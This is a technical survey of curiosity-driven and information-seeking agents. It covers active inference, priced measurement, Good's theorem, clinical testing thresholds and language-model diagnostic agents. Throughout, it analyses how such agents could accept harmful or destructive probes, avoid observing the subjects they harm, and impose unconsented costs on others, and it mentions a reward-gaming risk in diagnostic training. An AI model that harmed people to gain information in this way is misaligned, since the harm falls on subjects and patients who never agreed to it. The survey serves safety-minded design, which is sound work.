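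If the agent prefers all outcomes equally, every plan has the same expected value. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proves that the agent then maximises information gain, like the agents in the earlier sections.

The terms behave differently over time. In a fixed world, novelty fades as the agent learns the parameters, and salience fades as it becomes certain of the hidden state. If the hidden state keeps changing, salience persists because there is always more to learn about it. Ambiguity lasts as long as the sensor is noisy, and the preferences stay as the designer wrote them.

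### What harm costs

Expected free energy measures preferences and information in the same unit, so a preference acts as a finite penalty that enough information can outweigh. Suppose an agent's preferences give an unharmed subject probability 0.99 and a harmed one 0.01. Seeing an unharmed subject adds $-\ln 0.99 = 0.01$ nats to expected free energy, while seeing a harmed one adds $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$ nats. The difference is $\ln 99$, about 4.6 nats or 6.6 bits. If the alternative is to do nothing and learn nothing, the agent accepts a probe that is certain to harm the subject whenever the expected information gain exceeds this difference.

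| Information from the harmful probe | In nats | Gain minus the price of harm | Better choice | Chance of probing if the agent chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2.8 | −1.8 | Refuse | 14% |
| 6.6 bits | 4.6 | 0 | Either | 50% |
| 10 bits | 6.9 | +2.3 | Accept | 91% |

The last column applies to agents that do not always choose the best plan. In the scheme of Friston and colleagues, the agent picks plans with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, so the odds of probing are $2^b$ to 99 for a probe worth $b$ bits. An agent that faced the 4-bit choice five separate times would have about a 50% chance of harming a subject at least once, even though refusing is the better plan each time.

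The agent also compares the harmful probe with milder ones. Suppose a harmless probe offers 4 bits about some other question. The 10-bit harmful probe offers only 6 bits more, or 4.2 nats, which is less than the penalty for harm, so the agent takes the harmless probe. Once the harmless probe has less than 3.4 bits left to offer, the agent switches to the harmful one, even though its preferences have not changed.

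The penalty for a known chance of harm is proportionately smaller than the penalty for certain harm. If a probe harms one subject in ten at random, the expected penalty is 0.46 nats. One bit of information is 0.69 nats, so the agent accepts the probe to gain a single bit.

Lasting harm can carry a larger penalty, because expected free energy adds up over the steps of a plan. If the agent expects to see the injured subject for ten steps, the penalty is 46 nats, or 66 bits. If it expects to look elsewhere after the first step, the penalty is again 4.6 nats. An agent with preferences about observations therefore has a reason not to watch what happens to its subjects. Some versions of the theory define preferences over hidden states instead, so the agent is penalized for the harm it believes it has done, whether or not it looks.

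The penalty for harm grows slowly as the preference against it gets stronger, because the penalty is the negative logarithm of the preferred probability of harm. If the designer lowers that probability by a factor of ten thousand, from one in a hundred to one in a million, the penalty only triples, from 4.6 to 13.8 nats.

If the preferred probability of harm is zero, the penalty for it is infinite. The agent would then refuse any plan with some chance of harm, as long as it had another plan with none. But a realistic model rarely gives any event a probability of exactly zero. If every plan carries some chance of harm, every plan has infinite expected free energy, and the agent cannot distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a certainty. Replacing the zero with a tiny positive number lets the agent rank its plans again, but it also makes the penalty finite.

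### How much curiosity is enough?

The formulas so far give a nat of information the same weight as a nat of preference. Li and colleagues instead multiply the information gain by a curiosity weight $\beta$. Their guarantee of learning requires $\beta$ to be at least the lowest penalty per unit of information among the available probes. In the example above, if the 4-bit harmful probe is the only source of information left, $\beta$ has to be at least 1.66. At the standard weight of 1, the agent doesn't use the probe, so it avoids harming the subject but learns nothing more.

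The theorem has two other conditions. The agent's starting entropy $H_0$ must be finite, and the wrong hypotheses must, on average, predict higher penalties than the true one, by at least some margin $A$. The expected weight on wrong hypotheses then falls to $\epsilon$ at some point within

$$\frac{\beta H_0}{A\,\epsilon}$$

steps. With $H_0$ at 10 bits (6.9 nats), $\beta=1$, $A=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is about 1,400 steps. The second condition is demanding. If no outcome carries a penalty, $A$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, although an agent can obviously learn without penalties. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but may be stricter than necessary.

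One step in the proof also limits expected harm. If at least one available option has an expected penalty no greater than $\beta$ times its expected information gain, the agent will choose such an option. Doing nothing qualifies if it carries no penalty. The expected gains add up to at most $H_0$, so the expected penalties add up to at most $\beta H_0$. With 10 bits (about 6.9 nats) to learn, $\beta = 1$ and a penalty of 4.6 nats per harmed subject, the agent will harm at most 1.5 subjects on average, however long it runs.

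This does restrain the agent, but the restraint weakens as the agent has more questions to answer. If each of a thousand subjects has a separate 10-bit fact to learn, and only a harmful probe can reveal it, the agent harms all thousand. If the target keeps changing, the total information is unlimited over an unlimited lifetime, and so is the total harm.

Li and colleagues tested the curiosity weight in simulations. In the simplest one, an agent had to identify one of six hidden states using four actions, only one of which separated the states well. With too little curiosity, it did not learn reliably. In another, an agent studied a plume of pollution with a sensor that saturated above a certain reading, and each saturated reading incurred a penalty. The agent needed a larger weight when its readings were only weakly related to the unknown quantity, but too large a weight made its estimates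 worse.

A second theorem sets an upper limit on the agent's total regret, meaning how far its results fall short of the desired ones, and this limit rises with the largest curiosity weight used. In a simple optimisation test, once the agent was curious enough, smaller weights led to the least regret. Designers thus have some reason to keep curiosity low. A higher weight also reduces the information gain needed for the agent to accept a harm. At $\beta=2$, the threshold in the example falls from 6.6 bits to 3.3, so the agent accepts the 4-bit probe it used to refuse.

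### A model in which curiosity has no effect

Engineers often describe a moving system with a linear-Gaussian model. The next state is a weighted combination of the current state and the action, and each reading is a weighted combination of the state's components, with bell-curve noise added to both. *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* (Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, 2021) proves that expected free energy gives an agent no drive to explore in such a system. The information term is the same for every action, so only the preferences affect the agent's choices.

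With one hidden quantity, the information gained from a reading depends only on two variances from the earlier formula for a drifting target, $P$ for the agent's prediction and $R$ for the sensor's noise. An action changes the predicted value but neither variance. The agent still learns from its readings, but the amount doesn't depend on what it does.

Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, shows that a small change to the model brings curiosity back. If the sensor's noise depends on the state, the agent can act to reach a state with less noise. In Corva's example, $P$ is 2 and the noise variance is $1+x^2$ at position $x$. The agent expects to gain 0.55 nats if it stays at 0, where the noise variance is 1, and 0.17 nats if it moves to 2, where the variance is 5, so curiosity favours staying.

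This generally pulls the agent toward places where it can measure precisely. Corva compares it to walking closer to read a sign, or switching on a light before searching a room. Koudahl and colleagues describe an arena where strong winds disturb the agent's sensor, so an agent that maximises information gain looks for the calmer parts. If the target is an animal, the best place to measure may be right beside it, and an implanted sensor may be better still. When the animal's state keeps changing and $P$ never shrinks to zero, the pull toward precision does not weaken.

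Corva also measured this pull against the agent's preferences. In a simulated maze, one arm held a reward, and a cue showed which one, but the agent could read the cue only from nearby. When the cue lay in the arm the agent already favoured, the agent read it, learned that the reward was on the other side, and crossed over. An otherwise identical agent with fixed noise never left the first arm. Corva then moved the cue away from the favoured route. Information gain favoured moving toward the cue by 1.72 nats, but the agent's preferences favoured the other direction by 4.49 nats, and its first move followed the preferences. This agent planned only one step ahead. Planning further would let it account for the cue's value to later decisions, but Corva leaves open how far ahead it would have to plan to take the detour.

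Agents do accept a penalty for information when the penalty is smaller. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) built a maze with a safe ending worth 0.33 and a goal worth 1, where an agent could lose 1 by going to the wrong place. A cue showed where the goal was, but visiting it took a step and carried a penalty of about 0.1 nats. Agents without an information term did not seek the cue. Agents that had the term and could adapt their later actions to what happened used the cue and reached the goal reliably. In this maze the information also led to a preferred outcome, so curiosity and preferences were partly aligned.

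### Do preferences take over in the end?

Proponents of active inference argue that an agent turns from curiosity to pursuing preferred outcomes once it has resolved its uncertainty. Friston and colleagues describe preferences as costs or constraints on the search for information. The formula supports this argument if the world is fixed. When salience and novelty are near zero for every plan, the plans differ only in their outcomes, and the agent chooses the plans whose outcomes it prefers.

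However, "every plan" includes the harmful ones. If the information a harmful probe still offers outweighs the penalty the agent's preferences put on it, the agent uses the probe first and stops exploring afterwards. Otherwise, it avoids the probe and remains partly ignorant. Preferences therefore restrain the agent only as well as the designer has set them.

An agent without preferences has no goal to turn to when its curiosity fades. Furutanpey and Dustdar's PRIME, which learned to reach the exit of a maze and later stopped going there, keeps only the novelty term of expected free energy. They made all outcomes equally preferred and chose to drop salience, which would not have vanished by itself because it equals the entropy of the predicted state for an agent that can see the whole state. They also added a noise penalty to the standard formula, and once novelty is gone, this penalty alone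 ranks the agent's actions. They suggest using PRIME as a bonus on top of a task reward, with a weight that falls as the novelty fades, which would restore a preference.

The main objection is that the balance depends on how the designer specifies the preferences and the model. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that researchers have hardly studied how to specify preferences. They compared four agents in a grid world, with strong or weak goals and with or without intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions changed the world. The same curiosity term can therefore lead to more or less exploration depending on how the preferences are specified, even when the destination is the same.

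The model matters as much, because in the linear-Gaussian case one assumption about sensor noise determines whether curiosity affects the agent's behaviour at all. Corva points out that a modeller could make that assumption out of habit. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) also show, in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, that the rest of the active inference framework still works when expected free energy is replaced with other objectives, including pure knowledge-seeking.

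*Active Inference* (2026) argues that because the decision rule is fixed, unexpected behaviour must come from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or a wrong model, and it counts this as an advantage. This may help investigators explain an accident, but it does less to prevent one, because an agent that wrongly believes a probe is harmless will use it however strongly it prefers to avoid harm.

An agent can even be curious about whether a probe does harm. Suppose a probe either always harms subjects or never does, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it does. Trying it once would settle the question and gain 0.056 nats of information, while the expected penalty for harm is 0.046 nats, so the agent tries the probe even if it has nothing else to learn from it. In the risk term, the preferred probability of 1% for harm is a target, and a predicted chance of 1% matches it better than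 a chance of zero. In this example, the agent will test any such probe that it thinks has less than about a 2.7% chance of being harmful. If the designer lowers the preferred probability of harm to one in a million, the threshold falls to about 2.7 in a million.

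## Does putting a price on measurement stop the escalation?

A price on measurement can stop an information seeker from moving to harsher probes, but if the price is too low, the agent may skip the mild probes and use the harshest one first. The usual rule subtracts a probe's cost from its expected gain:

$$\text{net gain}(a)=\mathrm{EIG}(a)-\lambda\,c(a).$$

Here $c(a)$ is the cost of probe $a$, and $\lambda$ is the number of bits the agent must expect to gain for each unit of cost. Li and colleagues express the same trade-off with a curiosity weight $\beta$, where $\lambda=1/\beta$. The agent stops when no plan that includes another probe has a positive expected net gain.

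The rule has to apply to whole plans. In the blood-type example, an agent that evaluated the record and the blood test one at a time would choose neither, even if the combined penalty were close to zero, because each is uninformative without the other.

The price also limits total spending, just as the curiosity weight limited total penalties. With 4 bits to learn and $\lambda=0.1$, the agent will spend at most 40 units on average.

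### Pricing the records, the interview and the scan

Suppose that, in the example of the 16-valued trait, the records cost 1 unit, the interview 4 and the destructive scan 20.

| Plan | Bits gained | Cost | Net gain at $\lambda=0.1$ | Net gain at $\lambda=0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| Records and interview | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Scan | 4 | 20 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Records, interview and scan | 4 | 25 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

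At $\lambda=0.1$, an agent that plans ahead reads the records, holds the interview and stops. A scan would remove the one remaining bit of uncertainty, but it carries a penalty of 2 bits. At $\lambda=0.04$, the same agent scans immediately, without reading the records. The agent switches plans at $\lambda=1/15$, or about 0.067, where the two plans score equally: $3-5\lambda=4-20\lambda$.

An agent that looks only one step ahead needs a higher $\lambda$, above about 0.105, to start with the records. At $\lambda=0.1$ it scores the scan at 2.0 and the records at 1.9, so it chooses the scan and destroys the specimen.

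Whether the agent scans also depends on what it already knows. Once it has the results of the records and the interview, the scan adds only 1 bit, and the agent scans only if $\lambda$ is below 0.05. At $\lambda=0.06$, an agent that starts with no data scans, but one that already has those results does not. A designer could therefore save some specimens by giving the agent the records and interview results at the start.

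Penalizing measurement can also cause gradual escalation. Suppose the records instead give the exact value half the time and are blank otherwise. At $\lambda=0.1$, scanning immediately still has a net gain of 2.0, but reading the records first and scanning only if they are blank has a net gain of 2.9, because the agent incurs the scan's penalty only half the time. The agent now starts with the records and escalates to the scan when it needs to, which destroys half as many specimens as scanning every time.

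Some methods rank options by gain per unit of cost. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that search for the best option when each trial costs money, such as tuning a classifier on rented computers. One method in the paper picks the trial with the highest expected improvement per unit of cost, and stops when no trial's expected improvement is worth its cost. The paper proves that this method's expected final loss plus total cost is no worse than that of stopping after the first trial. An agent that applies the same ratio to bits ranks the records first (2 bits per unit of cost), the interview second (0.25) and the scan last (0.2). At $\lambda=0.06$ the agent stops after the interview, although scanning immediately would have a slightly higher net gain. At $\lambda=0.04$ it uses all three.

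Designers may find it easier to set a budget than a price. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) considers a searcher who pays to open boxes with unknown rewards. It proves that if the budget only has to hold on average, some price $\lambda$ with a suitable tie-breaking rule gives the best policy. In the specimen example, an average budget of 12.5 units corresponds to $\lambda=1/15$, where the scan and the mild pair tie. The agent gains the most by tossing a coin between them, so it destroys half of the specimens. A limit of 12.5 units on each specimen would rule out the scan.

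### Paying for one more experiment

Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, prove that an experimenter should stop when the reward for stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing, including any later experiments. In their simplest test, the experimenter estimates an unknown number from noisy readings. Each reading equals the number times a setting the experimenter chooses between 0.1 and 3, plus noise. The table gives the information gained, in nats, minus the total cost.

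| Cost per experiment | Stop after 1 | Stop after 2 | Stop after 3 | Stop after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.203 | 2.547 | 2.749 | **2.892** |
| 0.25 | 1.953 | **2.047** | 1.999 | 1.892 |
| 0.5 | **1.703** | 1.547 | 1.249 | 0.892 |

Without a cost, the experimenter runs all four experiments. A cost of 0.25 reduces this to two, and a cost of 0.5 to one. But the cost is the same at every setting, and the largest setting always gives the most information, so the experimenter still chooses the largest setting every time. If the setting were a drug dose, a fixed cost per dose would lead to fewer doses, each as large as possible. To get smaller doses, a designer would have to make the cost increase with dose size, as Eslami does with the penalty on strong interventions.

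An agent may also stop because it has not learned how informative another experiment could be. Cheng and Huan found that an agent's poor choices early in training yielded little information, which made further experiments look worthless, so the agent stopped before it could discover better choices. To counter this, early in training they often overrode the agent's decisions to stop.

If the unknown quantity doesn't change, even a small cost per measurement eventually stops an agent from measuring. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) uses this argument for a controller that can wait for more observations before committing itself. Each wait costs at least a fixed amount, while the benefit of another observation falls as information accumulates, so the cost of waiting eventually exceeds the benefit.

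The argument fails for a target that keeps changing. In the earlier example of a person's drifting stress level, each daily reading yielded 0.69 bits. If the price of a reading is 0.4 bits, the agent takes one every day. At 0.8 bits, a daily reading is no longer worthwhile, but the agent's uncertainty grows while it waits. Its best fixed schedule is then a reading about every four days, each yielding 1.27 bits. If the quantity can drift without limit, the agent's uncertainty eventually grows enough to justify a reading at any finite price, so raising the price makes readings less frequent but doesn't stop them.

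### Information that could change a decision

An information-gain agent that is penalized for measuring still values every bit equally. A value-of-information objective instead counts a fact only if it could change what the agent does. If the agent would treat the animal the same way whatever the trait is, no probe has any value, and even a tiny penalty stops it from reading the records. If the treatment depends only on the two bits in the records, the agent reads them and stops with 2 bits of uncertainty left.

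The basic result about value of information is Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It states that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Let $g(k,j)$ be the contribution that result $k$ makes to the expected utility of act $j$: the utility of the act in each state of the world, weighted by the probability of that state and result together. Then

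$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k g(k,j).$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act after seeing the result, while on the right it has to pick one act for all results. Seeing the result can't make the agent worse off, because it could ignore the result and choose the same act. The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the result.

Frank Ramsey had a version of the idea before Good, in unpublished notes from the 1920s that Skyrms found. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes another forerunner from 1931.

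The theorem assumes that the experiment doesn't affect what it measures. Skyrms illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a destructive test is worth having, even if the test costs nothing. The theorem also counts only the decision-maker's own utility. An agent that doesn't care about privacy would see no reason to leave a stranger's diary closed if reading it might improve a decision.

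Philosophers also dispute how far the theorem extends. It fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what the act is evidence of. In Skyrms's example, a subject can take a closed box alone or take a visible thousand dollars as well. A psychologist has put a million dollars in the box only if a test predicted that the subject would take it alone. The subject may look inside before choosing. Someone who follows evidential decision theory declines to look, because after looking they would take both, which is evidence that the box is empty. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories for them. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false more generally. They would replace it with advice to make one's act depend on the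 answer to a question, which looking first doesn't always achieve.

### When should a doctor stop testing?

Doctors have to weigh the value of a test against its risks. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derive two cut-off points for the probability of disease, and a test is worthwhile only between them. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

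Suppose a biopsy is always accurate but does harm equivalent to losing 1 week of healthy life. Surgery adds 50 weeks for a patient with cancer and subtracts 10 weeks for a patient without it. The table compares the options in expected weeks gained, relative to doing nothing.

| Chance of cancer | Uncertainty | Surgery now | Biopsy first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 bits | −9.4 | −0.5 | Do nothing |
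| 4% | 0.242 bits | −7.6 | 1.0 | Biopsy |
| 30% | 0.881 bits | 8.0 | 14.0 | Biopsy |
| 95% | 0.286 bits | 47.0 | 46.5 | Surgery |

The testing threshold is 2%, where the expected benefit of finding a cancer equals the week lost to the biopsy. The test-treatment threshold is 90%. Below 2% or above 90%, the doctor has no reason to perform a biopsy, even though it would remove all the remaining uncertainty.

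No price per bit could reproduce these choices. A biopsy of the patient at 95% yields more information than one of the patient at 4% and costs the same. An information-seeking agent that tests the patient at 4% must therefore also test the patient at 95%, even though that patient needs surgery anyway.

The thresholds depend on how bad each mistake would be. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a doctor who performs a prostate biopsy when the risk of high-grade cancer is above 10%. This implies that the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. However, Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz (2012), in *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, note that the traditional 2% threshold for breast biopsy came from several specific situations and was then extended to all patients.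 They built a model to find the threshold that would give patients the most years of healthy life.

Raising the price of a test can lead to more drastic action. If the biopsy in the example took 9 weeks from the patient instead of 1, a patient with a 30% chance of cancer would gain 8 weeks on average from immediate surgery but only 6 from having a biopsy first. The doctor would then operate immediately, and on average seven of every ten such patients would not have cancer. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* describes a similar effect with prostate biopsies. When the biopsy is more harmful, the modelled decision-maker chooses surgery directly if the surgery has little risk and a large benefit. A designer who raises the price of measurement should therefore check what the agent will do without the information.

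### Learning agents that pay to look

In most reinforcement learning, the agent observes its surroundings at every step without penalty. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it measures. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to measure the outcome or rely on its own estimate. It tries to maximise its reward after these penalties.

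In a chain of 11 positions, the agent replaced all its measurements with estimates in fewer than 30 episodes. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, it measured less than a standard agent but took a longer route. It averaged 10.5 measurements over 18.5 steps, while the standard agent took 14.0 steps and measured at every one.

In *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) found a flaw in this design. The agent updates its values for measuring and not measuring with the same reward and next state, but subtracts the fee only from the value of measuring. Measuring therefore always ends up with the lower value, however useful it is, and the trained agent chooses it only at random.

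Their own agent chooses its action as if it will know the outcome, then measures if the expected improvement in its later choices is worth the fee. Suppose one action is right with probability 0.8, another is right with probability 0.2, and the right one earns 1. Without measuring, the agent earns 0.8 on average. By measuring, it can always earn 1, so it should pay a fee of up to 0.2.

They tested the method in a small world where the agent could try again after a bad outcome, which made measuring worthwhile at fees up to 0.16. The table gives the average number of measurements per episode after training.

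| Fee | Best policy | Act-then-measure | Learn first, then plan | The 2020 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

A higher fee led to fewer measurements, but at a fee of 0.10 two of the three methods had stopped measuring even though it was still worthwhile. In a frozen-lake game with a fee of 0.05, the act-then-measure agent never measured when its moves were predictable. When half of its moves took it two squares instead of one, it measured about three times per episode and scored 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the 2020 agent.

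Later work gives agents more flexibility. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that can go several steps without observing. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) presents a broader model that includes observation at a cost as a special case. *SPARROW* (2026) describes a robot planner that can, at a cost, identify the kind of obstacle blocking its route and so estimate how long it is likely to stay. The planner skips an observation when the expected benefit doesn't justify the cost. On one map, removing the option to observe made the robot take 57% longer to reach its goal. With it, the robot made only 2.9 observations per episode and finished within 14.5 seconds of a robot that received the same information at no cost.

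These experiments show that a price can reduce how often an agent measures, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents escalation. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a doctor choosing between looking at a skin blemish and ordering a costly laboratory analysis, and their framework allows several kinds of measurement. But their experiments, like those of Krale and colleagues, gave the agent only one kind, so it could not switch to a more invasive one.

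### Harm that the agent doesn't pay for

A fee at the time of measurement can miss harm that appears later. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, study an app that encourages people to walk. The app can send a survey to learn how committed a user is to being active, but too many surveys make users less engaged, so its later suggestions have less effect. They divide the benefit of measuring into two parts:

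$$\text{advantage of measuring}=\underbrace{\text{immediate effect}}_{\text{never negative}}+\underbrace{\text{delayed effect}}_{\text{can be negative}}.$$

The immediate effect of measuring comes from making a better-informed choice, and it can't be negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. The delayed effect is how measuring changes the person's future state. The agent receives no separate penalty for measuring, and it learns about the burden on the person only from later rewards.

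Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations based on 42 users. When surveys did no harm, always sending them worked best. In some conditions where surveys were harmful, never sending them worked best, because an agent that chose when to send them had to cause harm to learn about it. When the best action depended more on the user's commitment, choosing when to send surveys could work significantly better than either fixed policy.

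This agent can learn to avoid burdening users because the burden reduces its own reward. If surveys upset people but didn't affect how much they walked, the agent would have no reason to send fewer. The same problem arises when the cost falls on someone else. Suppose the destructive scan costs 20 units, of which the agent pays 2 for electricity and the specimen's owner loses 18. If the agent counts only its own 2 units, its net gain at $\lambda=0.1$ is 3.8 from the scan and 2.5 from the records and interview, so it chooses the scan.

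The agent's own costs may also fall as it becomes more capable. At $\lambda=0.1$, it switches to the scan as soon as the scan costs less than 15 units. A faster scanner can bring the cost below that level without making the scan any less destructive. A separate charge for harm would not fall with the running cost. If destroying the specimen carried a charge of 18 units, even a scan that cost nothing to run would have a net gain of only 2.2, and the agent would still prefer the mild probes. But the designer has to anticipate each kind of harm and decide how much to charge for it.

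Value of information has another weakness when the agent's goal is very large. Suppose an agent is choosing a treatment for 100 million people, and a better choice would give each of them one more day of healthy life. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of revealing that choice is worth an expected 100 days. The agent would run it even if the subject lost 50 days, and there may be thousands of similar experiments. If the estimates are right, each experiment does more good than harm on average, although the subject bears all the harm and may not have agreed to it. If the true chance is one in ten million, each experiment is worth only 10 days and does five times as much harm as good. An agent would need a great deal of evidence to tell those two probabilities apart.

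## What do AI systems do when they can order tests or question people?

A language model that orders medical tests can choose probes ranging from a question to a biopsy, so it can escalate in ways that the agents in the measurement-fee experiments could not. One that questions people has fewer kinds of probe, but it can keep them talking, ask about private matters or push them toward particular answers. Most of the models that researchers have tested in these two roles did not maximise information gain, because their developers trained or instructed them mainly to get an answer right.

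### Diagnosis with a price on every test

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. A doctor or a program starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or program asks for. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. In early trials it answered "not available" instead, which hinted that the test didn't lead to the diagnosis.

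A visit costs $300 no matter how many questions the player asks, and each test costs what a large US health system charged for it in 2023. Nori and colleagues use dollars as a rough proxy for invasiveness and delay as well as expense.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
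| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians were generalists who attempted only the 56 most recent cases, without colleagues or search engines, so their score probably understates what a hospital would achieve.

The "panel" is a system called MAI-DxO, in which one model (here OpenAI's o3, from 2025) plays five roles. The first ranks the most likely diseases, and the second proposes up to three tests that best separate them, which informally seeks information gain. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and the fourth checks the panel's output for errors. The fifth, Dr. Stewardship, argues for the cheaper of two equally informative tests and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. This role can break ties that expected information gain alone cannot, such as between a scan and a dissection of equal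 accuracy.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

The panel still turns to more invasive tests when questions and milder tests leave the answer open, though putting a price on tests can make this escalation gradual. In a case published in June 2025, it asked a woman with breathlessness and swelling fifteen questions in three rounds, then ordered inexpensive blood tests. The results counted against its leading hypothesis, so it ordered X-rays of her legs and a needle biopsy of tissue from deep in her abdomen. Dr. Stewardship approved the biopsy because the panel's rules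 required proof from tissue.

Ordering tests one at a time rather than in batches can save money, because each result may make the next test unnecessary. On the 56 recent cases, the panel was right 83.9% of the time either way, but it spent $3,991 per case with single tests and $5,084 with batches.

### What the last few points of accuracy cost

The panel with a budget spends an average of about $3,000 per correct diagnosis. Combining several panels costs $4,787 more per case and produces 5.6 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. Each additional correct diagnosis costs about $85,000, or 28 times the budgeted panel's average.

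| Change | Extra cost per case | Extra accuracy | Cost per additional correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the budget | $2,338 | 2.0 points | $117,000 |
| Then combine several panels | $2,449 | 3.6 points | $68,000 |

Across all 304 cases, the two changes together add about $1.5 million in testing costs and 17 correct diagnoses. That may be worth paying when a missed disease is fatal, but an agent rewarded only for accuracy would make both changes no matter how much they cost.

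These figures show diminishing returns to testing, but they don't show whether the extra tests were more invasive. Ten more blood tests could add as much to the total cost as one more biopsy. Part of the combined version's cost also comes from adding together the tests that several panels ordered independently for the same patient.

### Does training lead to fewer tests?

In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models work through 2,896 published case reports, ordering tests turn by turn, and then trained a smaller model on the better runs. The smaller model's accuracy on 300 cases of rare disease rose from 46% to 69%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4. A clinician then rated the tests the models ordered in 100 of these cases, without knowing which model had ordered them.

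| Clinician's rating | Before training | After training | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate tests | 39.9% | 66.5% | 48.3% |
| Redundant tests | 49.1% | 18.4% | 35.8% |
| Safe tests | 89.6% | 89.0% | 86.1% |

Training cut redundant tests by more than half but left the share of safe tests almost unchanged. Hsu and colleagues selected the training runs for sound diagnostic reasoning and did not score them for safety, so the training provided little signal about which tests were dangerous.

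In a later experiment, Hsu and colleagues trained a larger model by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for a correct diagnosis and, to a lesser extent, for ordering tests that appeared in the case report. They gave credit for a test only if the model's leading hypothesis did not move further from the truth afterward. They chose not to require the hypothesis to move closer, partly because an agent rewarded for progress might keep changing its mind to collect more reward when it should stop.

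This reward trained the model to be right, with a small penalty for repeating tests but none for how much they cost. On 100 hard cases, accuracy rose from 46% to 70%, while the average investigation grew from 3.0 turns to 4.1 and the average cost rose from $841 to $1,011.

Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, did penalize testing. They trained a small model on 23,377 hospital cases with a score based on whether the diagnosis was correct, minus penalties for the number of tests, their total cost and requests for unavailable tests. Where the model's next step was uncertain, the method tried several options and rewarded the model's choice if it led to a higher score than the alternatives. The next table shows results on 750 new cases when Peng and colleagues removed parts of the method. The last column is the average cost divided by the average number of tests.

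| Version | Accuracy | Tests per case | Cost per case | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.1% | 2.10 | $36.65 | $17 |
| Reward for the correct diagnosis only | 47.3% | 2.55 | $52.30 | $21 |
| No penalty on the number of tests | 51.9% | 4.10 | $78.40 | $19 |
| No penalty on cost | 52.1% | 2.20 | $79.20 | $36 |

When the model was penalised for the number of tests but not their cost, it ordered about as many tests as before, but each cost twice as much. Cheng and Huan's simulated experimenter responded similarly to a fixed penalty per experiment. A limit on the number of probes can therefore leave an agent free to choose expensive ones, and could also leave it free to choose invasive ones.

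The full method also did better than a model that received each patient's whole record at once. That model was right in 50.2% of cases, using records that contained $395 worth of tests. An ideal reasoner could not do worse with the fuller record, so the difference must come from how well the two models used the information they had.

On a harder set of cases from a partner hospital, more testing did help. A rival system, DiagAgent-14B, was right in 34.2% of cases at $263 per case, while the model of Peng and colleagues was right in 30.1% at $17 per case. Each additional correct diagnosis cost about $5,900, roughly a hundred times the cheaper system's average cost per correct diagnosis.

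### What a dollar leaves out

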